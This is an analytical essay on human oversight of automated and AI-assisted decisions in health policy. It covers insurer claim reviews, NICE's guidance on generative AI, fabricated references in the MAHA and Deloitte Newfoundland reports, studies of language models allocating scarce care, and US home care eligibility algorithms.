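The speed doesn't show how many denials were wrong, since a mismatch between a diagnosis and a test can be a good reason not to pay. But a doctor who never opens the file can't notice a second condition that justified the test, or give the patient a reason beyond the mismatch. Former employees said Cigna knew many patients would pay the bill rather than appeal. The claims were typically for a few hundred dollars, so many mistakes probably went uncorrected.

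Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that this kind of review is common in health care. Their 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet*, *Who's really in the loop?*, calls human oversight of medical AI "symbolic reassurance" because clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning outputs properly. They add that a single reviewer, whom the rules treat as neutral, may miss harms to patients who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. In many poorer countries, clinicians have so many patients that constant review is unrealistic and may increase the risk. Their argument draws on social theory and earlier studies, and they don't measure how often review fails. The workload calculation supports their point about time, at least for understaffed offices.

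### What makes review work

In a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen propose that reviewers need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene, according to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. These requirements are sensible, but the evidence for them is uneven. The list also omits independent evidence about the case and feedback on mistakes, which may matter as much.

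Reviewers need time to read a file. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that earlier studies found time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely too much on a system. Those findings don't show whether an insurer's reviewers would catch many more errors if they had 12 minutes instead of two, or whether they would use the extra time to find reasons for agreeing with the software.

A reviewer also needs the authority to change an outcome in order to correct it. But authority isn't enough. Evidence from the courts shows that judges with full authority often used it to make decisions worse. Formal authority can also have little effect in practice. If managers demand a written justification for every override but none for an approval, a reviewer with 1.8 minutes per case will learn to approve.

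The case for independent evidence is stronger, though much of the support for it is indirect. The bird experiment suggests that people add most when they can judge a case well without the AI. England's doctors could do this when they corrected the shielding list, because they could tell which women no longer had the diabetes recorded in the data. An explanation of the AI's output seems to be a poor substitute for independent evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly affected performance, and explanations didn't affect the Dutch officers' trust in the software.

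Having reviewers record their own answer before they see the software's can make them more independent. An insurer could do this for a sample of cases at little cost. But the Dutch police officers followed advice mainly when it agreed with what they already thought, so committing to an answer first could make reviewers more stubborn. An insurer that tries this should check whether reviewers' final decisions improve.

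There is less evidence that knowledge of the system improves oversight. Roanne van Voorst held roundtables with 121 clinicians and 35 ethicists and engineers. Oversight got worse when clinicians lacked digital skills, according to a catalogue entry for *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*. Roundtables can reveal why clinicians struggle, but they can't measure how many errors training would prevent.

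Having to answer to other people seems to reduce automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research that found this effect, and suggests that it matters for experts with high public visibility, such as judges. A claims reviewer whose name never appears on a letter is under much less pressure to answer to others.

Feedback is the condition with the least direct evidence here. A reviewer who approves a wrongful denial may never learn of the mistake unless the patient appeals and someone tells the reviewer the result. An insurer could provide feedback by planting cases with known errors among the real ones and stopping the planted cases before they affected a patient. If reviewers caught 20 of 50 planted errors, the insurer would estimate that they catch 40%, with a margin of about 14 percentage points either way. The insurer would also have to plant correct recommendations and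 count how many were wrongly rejected, because reviewers could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

Green would require evidence of this kind before a government adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm, show that human review improves decisions, publish its case and win public approval. He calls this institutional oversight, and it would put the burden on the people who buy the software and set the workload. A small district office choosing which streets to spray could hardly run a trial for every software update, so the amount of evidence required would have to depend on the stakes.

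Other proposals also move responsibility away from the individual reviewer. W. Nicholson Price II of the University of Michigan Law School argues that oversight of medical AI relies too much on clinicians checking each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Abulibdeh and colleagues want the organisations that design and deploy a system to be liable for it, and communities to have the power to suspend a harmful one.

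Institutions can find a pattern of wrongful denials that no single reviewer would see, but a patient who has lost her treatment still needs someone who has read her file. The insurer with 600 cases a day could check a sample of its automatic approvals and use most of its 90 careful reviews for patients it was about to refuse. If the software recommended more refusals than the insurer's staff could review, the insurer would have to hire more reviewers or refuse fewer people.

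## What happens when language models draft health policy or weigh its trade-offs?

A claims reviewer with enough time can check software's recommendation against the patient's file. Officials who use a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to write new text on request, may find its output harder to check, because the model may have written the only summary of the evidence they will read.

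Suppose a health ministry has 10 million dollars to spend either on bonuses that keep nurses in remote clinics or on a drug for 20 children with a rare disease. It could ask a model to find and summarise the studies on each option, to draft the minister's briefing, or to recommend which option to fund. Someone can check the summary against the studies, and the briefing against its references. But the recommendation also depends on how many hours of travel to a distant hospital are as bad as losing a year of a child's life, which nobody can look up in a study.

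### Finding and summarising evidence

To prepare evidence for a health policy, reviewers search databases for studies, screen out the irrelevant ones, extract the results from the rest and combine them. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments are worth paying for. Its *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024) describes searching and screening as better established uses of AI than extracting data or writing the code that combines results.

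Even for screening, a high accuracy score can mislead. If a search finds 2,000 papers and 40 are relevant, a tool that rejects every paper is 98% accurate but finds none of the relevant ones. Reviewers need to know how many of the 40 a tool keeps. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* describes a blinded programme that compared language models with completed human reviews at each stage, and notes that large evaluations of this quality remain limited.

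Good evidence is also scarce for economic models, which are used to calculate a treatment's cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025) found 25 publications on using generative AI for this work. More than 90% were conference abstracts from 2024 by commercial authors, and NICE warned of a high risk of bias.

NICE also ran tests with outside companies. In one, Value Analytics Labs used its AI tool to rebuild a published American model of lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and then adapt it to the UK. The drug's cost per QALY was $236,000 in the published model and $360,000 in the rebuilt one, a 53% increase. NICE thought the two models had probably started from different costs for each age group. The company considered the rebuilt model good enough to continue because the main aim was to test the adaptation.

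Whether an error of that size matters depends on how much the payer will spend per QALY. A payer with a limit of 100,000 dollars would refuse the drug on either figure, but one with a limit of 300,000 would accept it on the published figure and refuse it on the AI's. NICE reports that the AI tools reached consistent conclusions about cost-effectiveness in key scenarios, which is reassuring for treatments far from the limit but less so for those close to it. Experts also had to choose which inputs to change for the UK and step in when ambiguities arose. NICE doesn't yet know how much time the tool would save after counting the experts' time.

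Models can also look for faults in other people's evidence. When a company submits a treatment to NICE, an independent external assessment group critiques its case. *Mock EAG-Style Reviews Using Generative AI to Anticipate HTA Critique* (2026) reports on a tool that drafted such a critique in under two hours. The tool listed 19 problems, of which 16 were valid and three were false alarms, and it invented no trials or figures.

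This looks like a safer way to use a model, because a false alarm takes up some of an expert's time, while an error in a summary may go straight into the decision. But the figure of 16 out of 19 measures only how often the faults the tool flagged were valid, and a committee also needs to know which faults it missed. The study concludes that the tool found most of the important ones. With so few problems in the sample, the results could be quite different for another drug.

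### What NICE allows

NICE lets companies use AI in the evidence they submit, but says they should use it only where it adds demonstrable value. They should also discuss their plans with NICE, declare what they used and explain what people contributed. If a more familiar and explainable method might work, they should present that first. NICE is most cautious about using AI to estimate how much better one treatment is than another, because an error there could easily change the recommendation. It wants companies to check those estimates with other methods. The company remains accountable for everything it submits. NICE and the World Health Organization both advise that AI should augment people's work instead of replacing it.

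NICE aims to halve the staff time needed for each piece of guidance by 2030, according to its plan for 2026/27, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*. Suppose a piece of guidance now takes 1,000 hours. A tool that saves 600 hours of drafting but adds 200 hours of checking would reduce the total to 600, which misses the target of 500. NICE would then have to find a better tool, accept missing the target or check less. It plans to publish a best-practice framework for AI in evidence reviews by March 2027.

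NICE has a sensible procedure for testing its generative AI tools. According to *Governance and Safeguards to Evaluate Generative AI Tools at NICE*, by Sonabend-Friend, Merchant and colleagues, staff decide in advance what counts as success, keep the final test data separate from the data they use to adjust the tool, and then run the tool alongside real work. Early tests cover "Committee Discussion and Interpretation of the Evidence". This may only mean writing up a committee's reasoning, but NICE has also considered using AI in the reasoning itself, as Citeline's *AI Could Be Used ‘In The Deliberation’ Of HTA Reviews In England* reported from its 2025 conference. For now, committees of people make the recommendations, but *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026) lists "committee simulation modelling", in which models represent several perspectives, as a future possibility.

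Many other assessment bodies haven't said what they will accept. In 2024 NICE noted that Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, was developing guidance, and that the Guidelines International Network had set up a working group. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, worked with NICE on a report about AI tools for internal use. According to a library's summary of the institute's *Care and consideration* (2026), there is little regulation or guidance for many possible uses in the public sector.

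### False references in two government reports

In May 2025 the US government published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, from a commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The news site NOTUS found that some of the hundreds of studies it cited didn't exist. According to PolitiFact, at least seven references were faulty. Four were to papers that didn't exist, and three misdescribed real findings. Fortune (2025) reports that Mariana Figueiro, who researched screen time and sleep, told NOTUS that her study was of college students, not children, and that the report named the wrong journal.

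The evidence that somebody used AI is strong but indirect. eWeek reports that *The Washington Post* found a citation marker used by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in some of the report's web addresses. The marker suggests that an OpenAI tool supplied at least some of the references, but it doesn't show who used the tool or whether AI wrote any of the report's text or recommendations. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of the website Retraction Watch, said the errors were typical of generative AI but that he didn't know whether the government had used it, according to the *New York Times* article archived in News Sniffer's *White House Health Report Included Fake Citations*.

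The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues" and promised an update, according to Michigan Public's *White House acknowledges problems in RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' report* (2025). A corrected version appeared the same day. Asked about AI, Leavitt said she "can't speak to that", as Food Ingredients First reports, and referred the question to Kennedy's department. The department didn't reply to PolitiFact. Formatting doesn't explain why the report presented a study of college students as one of children.

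The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had a similar problem with a report for which it paid the consulting firm Deloitte nearly 1.6 million Canadian dollars. The 526-page Health Human Resources Plan, released in May 2025, was meant to guide ten years of hiring in a health service short of nurses and doctors. In November, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* revealed at least four references to papers that don't exist or appear not to.

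Some of these references supported claims about money. The plan cited a cost-effectiveness study of rural nurses to support its claim that paying staff to stay costs less in the medium and long term than recruiting and training new ones. Martha MacLeod, one of the study's supposed authors, told The Independent that her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for one. Gail Tomblin Murphy said that another paper under her name "does not exist", and that she had worked with only three of the six other people listed as its authors. A language model can easily make this kind of error because it generates text that resembles its training data, and a familiar researcher's name with a plausible title resembles a real reference.

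Deloitte said that AI hadn't written its Newfoundland health report but had been used selectively to support a small number of citations, according to Particle.news' *Deloitte Accused of Fake Citations in $1.6 Million Newfoundland Health Report*. The firm called itself "fully responsible for the quality of our work", according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The health department said that Deloitte had acknowledged the incorrect references but stood by its findings. VOCM reports that the firm had to review all the citations and tell the government what it found. The government promised a strict review of AI use, according to CTV News.

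Deloitte said its corrections wouldn't change the findings. That may be true, since bonuses for existing staff could well cost less than recruitment. But if a conclusion stays the same after a study is removed, it wasn't based on that study, and officials who read the plan were misled about how much evidence there was. The province also asked the firm to check its own work, although an independent reviewer would have had less interest in finding that nothing needed to change.

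At three minutes per reference, one person could check that all the references in a 500-reference report exist in 25 hours. Checking whether each study supports the claim would take 250 hours at 30 minutes each, but only this slower check would have caught the mistake about Figueiro's college students. A ministry could look up every reference and read in full the studies behind its main recommendations. NICE's rule on declaring AI would also help officials decide where to look first. The Newfoundland plan carried no such declaration when The Independent published its findings.

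### What models choose when care is scarce

Researchers have also recently begun to ask models the kind of question that the ministry faces over its 10 million dollars. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares how models and people choose between transplant patients, and describes itself as among the first studies to test whether the two agree on medical dilemmas.

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested how often 11 models favoured each of four principles of medical ethics when the principles conflicted. Every model favoured justice most often, mostly in the form of equal distribution, with less weight on need.

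Whether money is divided equally or by need can decide who gets treated. Suppose four patients share a fund of 100,000 dollars. Three need treatment costing 10,000 each, and the fourth, who is the sickest, needs treatment costing 70,000. Equal shares give each patient 25,000, so three receive more than they can use and the sickest goes untreated. Dividing the money by need treats all four. If the fund held only 70,000 dollars, a health ministry would have to choose between treating the sickest patient and treating the other three, and people who care about fairness could reasonably disagree about which to choose.

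The eleven models had the same first choice, but their answers weren't independent, because developers train their models on much of the same text and often copy each other's methods. The agreement was also limited, since the models differed more clearly once the researchers left justice out of the comparison.

*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with doctors on the more routine problem of which preventive services to offer when time is short. Seven models, playing 137 simulated physicians, answered a survey that real physicians had already taken. They rated services for two patients, once for a 40-minute visit and once for a 20-minute visit with only five minutes for prevention. The study used three prompt structures to test whether the prompt's structure affected the ratings.

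It compared both the doctors and the models with a "gold standard" based on how many years of life each service adds. This standard is useful if the goal is for patients to live as long as possible. But a hearing test may greatly improve an old woman's life without lengthening it, and a model that matched the standard perfectly would rank that test near the bottom of her list.

The seven models were older or smaller ones from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, such as GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1. All three companies have since released stronger models, so the results may not apply to the models a ministry would use now. Stronger models will probably make fewer factual mistakes about preventive care. There is less reason to expect their priorities to move closer to the public's, because developers don't usually train them for that.

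*Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) simulates a committee of five agents debating how a country should pay for universal health coverage within a fixed budget. They can choose a single public payer, a public plan alongside subsidised private ones, or several regulated payers with strict price controls. In each of 20 rounds, every agent writes a message and records its preferences, and the next agent receives everything written so far.

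The program always picks the most probable next word, so the same starting text should produce the same debate. But sometimes two words are almost equally probable, and a tiny difference in the calculation can change which one the program picks. Later agents then respond to a different message. The researchers examined whether such a change affected the committee's preferences or only its wording. This matters to a minister deciding whether to rely on a simulated committee, because a recommendation that depends on a near tie between two words is a weak basis for reorganising a health service.

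The main runs used one small model from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and stronger models have appeared since. Five agents running on the same model may also share its blind spots. Members of a real committee can bring knowledge that the others lack, such as what happens in a remote town when the only nurse leaves.

The wording of a question can affect a model's answer even when the model answers alone. In *Simulating Lay Health-Seeking Behavior with LLM Personas and Illness Vignettes*, Harada (2026) tested a model playing an ordinary person deciding what to do about an illness, and warned that such answers may depend on how the prompt frames the question and which situations the researcher picks. An official who asks "Should we deny 20 children this drug?" may get a different answer from one who asks "Should we let six clinics lose their nurses?" The ministry could ask both questions, change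 the order of the options and report how often the answer changed.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites studies of kidney allocation in which people, too, disagreed widely and changed their answers, and it tests whether models show the same disagreement and indecision. If half the public hesitates over a choice, a minister learns that the question is hard and that many people will object to either answer. A model that recommends the same option every time would hide this from her. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025) tested models on hypothetical patients and explicitly doesn't endorse using models to allocate real organs.

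### Could a model speak for the public?

Suppose the ministry's model has summarised every study correctly. The drug would give each of the 20 children five more years of life, or 100 years in all. The bonuses would spare 4,000 people 25 hours of travel each, or 100,000 hours. The options cost the same, so the ministry should buy the drug if a year of a child's life is worth more than 1,000 hours of other people's travel. As with school closures, the studies don't include this exchange rate.

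A model could therefore get a perfect score for its summary and still recommend the clinics because it treated a year of life as worth 500 hours. The score is a good reason for the minister to trust the totals, but not to adopt that rate or let the model set it.

Defenders of a larger role for AI can reply that somebody has to set the rate, and the usual alternative is a small committee, such as Oregon's commission of 11. Language models learn from the writing of millions of people, so a ministry could ask one to answer as thousands of different citizens, including nurses, parents and people in remote towns, for far less than it would cost to interview that many people. Such a committee cannot include so many kinds of people, and its members may have professional interests in the result.

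This is a serious argument, but it depends on whether the simulated citizens answer as real ones would. Models learn from writing on the internet, which isn't a fair sample of the population, and developers also train them to prefer some answers to others. The ministry would have to survey real people and compare their answers with the simulated ones, group by group. If 70% of the public preferred the drug and 30% the clinics, a model that always chose the drug would match the majority but leave out the 30%, many of whom might live near the clinics.

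Predicting most of a committee's decisions correctly would be weak evidence that a language model represents anyone's values. If a committee approved 92 of its last 100 treatments, a program that approved everything would be right 92% of the time. Researchers would have to check how well the model predicted the eight refusals.

A model that passed these tests would give the ministry a good estimate of public opinion, but that wouldn't give the model the authority to spend public money. Resembling the public doesn't give a committee that authority either. Oregon's commission had it because elected legislators created the commission and could replace it. The reply is therefore stronger as a criticism of narrow committees than as a case for replacing them with a model. A committee could use the estimate to see where its priorities differ from the public's, then either change them or explain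 why it kept them.

People may also change their minds once they have heard the evidence and listened to one another. NICE runs public dialogues, called NICE Listens, in which participants question experts with different views and then make recommendations. In August 2026 NICE announced that the next one would be about AI, including what part it should play in NICE's own work. Before the participants meet, NICE could use a simulated panel to predict their views at the start and end of the dialogue, and then compare the predictions with what the participants say.

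## Do technical outputs crowd out public debate?

If a simulated panel can predict what citizens would say, officials may see less reason to ask them. Critics worry more broadly that a forecast, score or ranking in health policy can make a contestable public choice look like a technical matter, so that people stop debating it. This effect is known as depoliticisation. The criticism is much older than today's AI, and the fullest evidence for it in health care concerns simple scoring rules.

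### Habermas and Porter on experts and politics

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described three ways expertise can relate to politics in his 1963 essay *The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion*. The essay appeared in English in *Toward a Rational Society* (1970), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas* describes as an attempt to apply his theory of rationality to contemporary society, including its technocratic structures.

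In the decisionistic model, which Habermas traced to the sociologist Max Weber, experts work out the means and political leaders choose the ends. For example, a minister asks experts how many infections a school closure would prevent, then decides whether to close the schools. Weber thought reason couldn't settle a conflict between ultimate values, so the minister's choice is ultimately an act of will. Voters choose the minister but take little further part in the decision.

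In the technocratic model, experts work out what the situation requires and the minister carries it out, with almost nothing left to decide. Habermas objected that technical progress seems to follow its own logic only because people overlook the interests that steer it. He also objected to technical rationality, which treats a dispute about ends as a problem of finding efficient means. For example, a minister who knows the cheapest way to prevent infections still has to decide how many missed school lessons to accept.

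Habermas preferred the pragmatistic model, in which experts and politicians question each other. People's values influence which techniques the experts develop, and learning what is possible leads people to reconsider their values. Parents who want schools open no matter what may change their minds when they see a forecast. The modellers may add an option, such as teaching half the pupils at a time, because parents asked about it. Habermas thought this exchange had to include the general public, and he doubted that modern societies met the conditions for it.

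In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials adopt strict quantitative rules when powerful outsiders distrust them, because numbers make decisions look impersonal and fair. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, for example, standardised its cost-benefit analysis in response to opposition from railways, electricity companies and rival agencies. French state engineers also calculated costs and benefits, but their secure position left them freer to use their own judgement.

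Porter's account complicates the charge that formulas depoliticise decisions. If agencies adopt formulas because people are already attacking their decisions, the formulas are partly a result of public conflict. Critics who find a formula alongside a frustrated public still have to show which came first.

### Three claims that evidence could test

The charge combines three claims:

1. Options that a model leaves out drop off the public agenda.
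2. People argue about whether an output is accurate instead of what the policy should achieve.
3. Officials use the output to avoid answering for a choice.

Saltelli, Bammer, Porter and colleagues (2020) express all of these concerns in a *Nature* manifesto, *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*. They ask modellers to test their assumptions, avoid needless complexity, examine whose interests a model's framing serves, consider the side effects of putting a number on something, and admit what they don't know. They warn that once a single number dominates a discussion, people can overlook other estimates and explanations. They also say that politicians shouldn't be able to shift accountability onto models of their own choosing. They call for fuller disclosure, not an end to modelling, and argue from examples without measuring any change in public debate.

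Bartl (2024), in *Social and Ethical Implications of Digital Crisis Technologies*, applies similar arguments to the simulation models that governments used during COVID-19. The most common kind divided the population into groups, such as susceptible, infectious and recovered people, and calculated how many would move between groups. Most simulations compared what would happen if a government took different measures.

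A model can compare only the policy options that modellers enter. Suppose they enter two-week and four-week school closures. Better data may change which of the two ranks higher, but no data can make smaller classes rank first. Bartl cites Eyert's research on Germany, where none of the models included the option of leaving schools and daycare centres open.

This is good evidence that modellers omitted an important option, but weaker evidence that the option was left out of public debate. Parents and ministers could still argue for open schools even if no one had simulated them. To support the stronger claim, a researcher would have to show that German officials gave open schools less consideration than they would have without the models.

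Bartl also warns of an "epistemization of the political", in which politicians follow scientific claims when they should be weighing values. Responsibility can then become so diffuse that nobody clearly answers for the result. But he notes that policymakers can select evidence either to support a lockdown or to prevent one. If so, policymakers still make the choice, and the models have made it easier for ministers to present that choice as the scientists'. This fits the claim about avoiding responsibility better than it fits Habermas's technocratic model.

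His article is conceptual, with no interviews with ministers or analysis of parliamentary debates. His concerns about AI are about the future, since he finds that AI played no role among the pandemic simulation models.

Other writing on AI in public health adds little evidence. Sreya (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in public health*, warns that AI could become a "technocratic distraction". For example, tools that predict each person's risk may draw attention away from housing, education and working conditions. This version of the claim about the agenda is plausible, but it comes from an opinion article with no new data. Couture, Roy and colleagues, in *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, reviewed 243 articles from searches that ended in November 2021. Their summary of themes does not list the loss of public debate, but it does list "social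 acceptability", with the example of how to gain popular support for interventions that use AI. Researchers who ask how to gain support already assume that the public's role is to accept a policy, and they give less thought to how people might help choose it.

### How a home care assessment becomes a yes or no

The best evidence comes from home care in the United States. In *Calculated Need*, Osman, Paul and Weil (2025) compare the algorithms that Mississippi, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey and Washington, DC use to decide who qualifies for home care. All three work for Upturn, an advocacy group that wants universal home care and thinks no eligibility algorithm can be good. The tools they studied are rule-based and use no machine learning. People chose every question, weight and cut-off.

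Medicaid must pay for a nursing home for anyone who qualifies, but most home care is optional for states. In 1981, hoping to save money by replacing nursing home care, Congress allowed states to offer much more home care to people who would otherwise need to live in an institution. Federal law doesn't define this "institutional level of care", so each state writes its own definition, and private contractors usually help turn it into an algorithm.

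The algorithms are hard to obtain. *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) describes public records requests sent to all 50 states. Fewer than half provided documents, and four explicitly refused, citing the commercial interests of the companies that built the tools. The study obtained algorithms from only five places, three through its requests and two because state agencies had already released them. These five may therefore be more open than most states, or their algorithms may differ in other ways.

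All five use the same questionnaire, the interRAI Home Care assessment, and turn it into a decision in much the same way:

1. An assessor visits the applicant and works through more than 250 questions. For everyday tasks such as dressing and eating, the assessor records the most help that the person needed in the past three days, from 0 (none) to 6 (total dependence).
2. The algorithm discards most of the answers. New Jersey uses 12 questions and Nebraska about 70.
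3. It ignores needs below a minimum rating. Washington counts an everyday task if someone has to set things up for the person, which is a rating of 1. Nebraska starts at 2, for supervision, and New Jersey usually starts at 3, for limited physical help.
4. It combines what is left. Mississippi, Missouri and Washington add up points and compare the total with a threshold. Nebraska and New Jersey check whether the person fits one of several profiles, such as needing help with three everyday tasks.

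Suppose a woman needs limited help with three everyday tasks and has no other problems. She fits one of New Jersey's eligibility profiles, so she qualifies there. In Washington, each of those tasks earns one point, so she has 3 of the 9 points she needs. She would reach 9 only if she needed maximal help with all three.

### One person under five sets of rules

Osman and colleagues ran all five algorithms on the anonymised assessment of a person who had received home care in Missouri for years and lost it when the state changed its rules. The person needed limited help with personal hygiene and dressing the lower body, some help setting up for bathing and walking, and a lot of help with housework and shopping. The assessment also recorded incontinence, poor balance, severe pain, heart failure, diabetes and a past stroke.

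| Place | What the rules require | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 50 points | 87.5 points: eligible |
| Nebraska | One of four profiles | Fits the first: eligible |
| New Jersey | One of three profiles | Too little need in everyday tasks: ineligible |
| Missouri | 18 points | 9 points: ineligible |
| Washington, DC | 9 points | 7 points: ineligible |

The published description isn't detailed enough to recalculate every result. For example, the profile requires three limitations, but the description mentions only two everyday tasks at the level Nebraska counts. The third limitation must have been something else, perhaps incontinence.

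In the comparison, the same answers produced opposite decisions because states had made different choices about what matters and how much, so the questionnaire doesn't determine who gets care. The comparison doesn't show how often this happens, because the team picked someone who had just lost care. It also can't show that debate has shrunk, because voters in Mississippi and New Jersey might want different things from Medicaid, and their rules would then differ even if both states had debated them thoroughly.

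### Washington, Missouri and Nebraska

Osman and colleagues argue that states depoliticise eligibility in four ways. Agencies claim their tools accurately find the "right people". They defer to the companies that supply the tools. They talk about the assessment but say little about the algorithm that scores it. They also keep the assessment, the algorithm or both out of public view.

The claim of accuracy often rests on studies of the questionnaire, which have found that two assessors tend to give the same person similar ratings and that the ratings agree with older scales. Even if both assessors agree that a man needs help with bathing, their agreement doesn't settle whether the state should pay for it. The studies didn't test the algorithm used to decide that.

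#### Washington, DC

Washington changed its questionnaire and algorithm in July 2018. Of the 1,591 people whose eligibility it reviewed by April 2019, 14%, or about 220, lost home care because they didn't meet the new standard. When the Medicaid agency proposed the matching regulations, legal advocates objected that the assessment now covered only three days instead of seven. Someone whose pain comes and goes might have three good days. The agency replied that the new questionnaire required three days, that people remember a shorter period more accurately, and that applicants could ask for another date.

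The agency deferred less to the supplier elsewhere. It left out every question in the questionnaire's section on cognition and the question about a diagnosis of dementia, and defended this by pointing to the behaviour its own algorithm measured. It also stopped considering whether people needed help preparing meals, which had been part of its previous assessment. If the agency could ignore the supplier's questions when it chose to, it can't attribute the whole result to the supplier.

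Advocates also wanted the agency to post the questionnaire and manual online and to send people their scores when it turned them down. The agency said its licence prevented it from posting the documents, though interRAI sells both to the public for $71.95. It also said the law didn't require it to send the scores.

#### Missouri

Missouri's legislature raised the threshold for home care from 21 points to 24 in 2017 as part of a plan to reduce spending. The state's health department worried that people who should qualify were losing care, so it set out to design a new scoring system. Unusually, it published the draft algorithm in December 2018.

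Home care users and their advocates could read the draft but struggled to tell what it would do. Upturn and Legal Services of Eastern Missouri therefore ran it on a sample of real assessments and found that up to 66% of the people then eligible would lose their care. Mercer, a consultancy the state hired to test a later version, put the figure at 19%. The state revised the algorithm again and estimated that the final version would exclude 8% to 9%, but nobody audited that version before it took effect. It was fully in force from October 2024.

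Missouri seems to have had no independent way to tell who had been wrongly excluded. As far as the published record shows, it adjusted the rules until the number of people losing care looked acceptable, which is a value judgement about how large a cut to make. Osman and colleagues make a weaker argument, that an objective test would have found a similar share of people eligible each time. This isn't quite right, since correcting mistakes in a good test also changes its results.

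The algorithm also narrowed the written policy. The same Missouri regulations apply to nursing homes and home care, but nursing home assessors have more discretion. They can count help with stairs, which the home care questionnaire excludes. They also give points for therapy that a patient is supposed to have each week, while the home care algorithm counts only sessions from the past seven days. A man whose therapist was ill that week could score 3 points for therapy in the nursing home assessment and 0 in the home care one.

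#### Nebraska

Nebraska hired the consultancy Optumas to help it choose a questionnaire and build an eligibility algorithm, which it began using in July 2021. Meeting minutes that Upturn obtained show that Optumas found Nebraska would approve a larger share of people than five other states, and asked whether officials wanted that. "It is up to you whether or not you want to tighten it up," the consultants said, adding that some states adjust their rules to suit their budgets. An official replied that they worried more about wrongly excluding people than wrongly including them, and that the high rate "aligns with our values". A consultant also called the idea that eligibility is clear-cut "a myth".

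Translating Nebraska's policy into an algorithm also changed it in small ways. The state's regulations had counted washing one's hair as part of bathing, but the questionnaire excludes washing one's hair or back. The state removed hair from the regulations, which still refer to bathing "each part of the body". Someone who can't wash her own back now counts as able to bathe without help. Nebraska has to invite public comment when it changes a regulation, but not when it decides how an algorithm will apply one.

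### How well the cases support the charge

The claim that options disappear has some support. Upturn wants everyone who needs home care to have a right to it, and neither a points threshold nor a set of profiles can represent that option. But Congress had restricted home care to people who would otherwise be in institutions long before these five algorithms existed. Osman and colleagues expect that states would use waiting lists or smaller care packages to limit spending if that restriction were lifted. The budget, and the federal law behind it, probably do more than the algorithms to keep universal care off the agenda. The option had not vanished altogether, because three members of Congress introduced a bill in 2023 to make home care an entitlement, though it didn't pass.

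There is better evidence that people argue about accuracy. Advocates in Washington devoted their comments to assessment periods, dementia questions and access to a manual. When someone loses care, the main remedy is an individual appeal, and winning it doesn't change the algorithm for anybody else. Osman and colleagues say that these appeals leave legal aid lawyers little time to challenge the policy as a whole. Federal funding conditions also bar many legal aid organisations from bringing class actions.

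But an argument about accuracy can also be an argument about what a policy should achieve. Whether three days are enough depends partly on how much the city minds refusing a person whose illness fluctuates. In Missouri, a technical test produced a figure, 66%, that anyone could understand and object to. Osman and colleagues credit the advocates' engagement with the state for the much smaller cut that followed. The case shows that a dispute over scoring can lead to a less severe policy, though it's unclear how much the public pressure achieved, because the agency's own doubts and Mercer's audit may also have contributed.

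Washington's reply about the three-day period best fits the claim about avoiding responsibility. The agency had chosen the questionnaire, then cited the questionnaire's requirements as a reason for its rule. The evidence from Nebraska is more mixed. In private, an official there defended a generous standard by appealing to values and accepted that the state had made the choice. The exchange resembles Habermas's pragmatistic model, in which experts and decision-makers question each other, except that the public wasn't there. People who depend on home care could have learned of it only from the minutes.

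Secrecy and deference to technical authority can each prevent public debate, and much of this evidence concerns secrecy. People who don't know that an algorithm exists can't object to it, but they haven't been persuaded that eligibility is a technical matter. A state could remedy secrecy by publishing the algorithm and inviting comments. It would be harder to change the minds of people who had seen the rules and concluded that only experts should discuss them. The three case studies contain little evidence about what the public believed.

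### When a rule starts a debate

An explicit rule can also expose a choice that officials used to make out of public view. Missouri's nursing home assessors may be more generous, but an outsider can't test their judgment on a thousand old cases to find out whom they favour. Upturn could test the draft algorithm this way because it applied the same rules to everybody. Oregon's list of treatments likewise allowed residents to object to tooth caps ranking beside appendicitis surgery. In Arkansas, where a new algorithm cut the hours of nearly half the people receiving home care in 2016, advocates organised against it and took the state to court.

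This defence depends on people being able to see the rule and its effects. Publishing the logic wasn't enough in Missouri, where advocates also needed assessment data and someone who could analyse them. A machine-learning model would be harder to read than Missouri's points system, though outsiders with the data could test its results in the same way.

Political decisions made without models can also be arbitrary. Medicaid must provide home care to children who need it, without the restrictive test that adults face. This entitlement ends on their 21st birthday, when many have to apply under the adult rules even though their needs haven't changed. That age limit didn't come from a formula. In 2017, Missouri's legislature lowered the limit on spending for personal care at home from 100% to 60% of the cost of a nursing home. According to a home care association that Osman and colleagues cite,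 people with the greatest needs went from six hours of care a day to four. Elected representatives made that cut in public, which gives it more democratic authority than a contractor's scoring decision, but a 60% limit doesn't necessarily reflect people's needs any better than a points threshold does.

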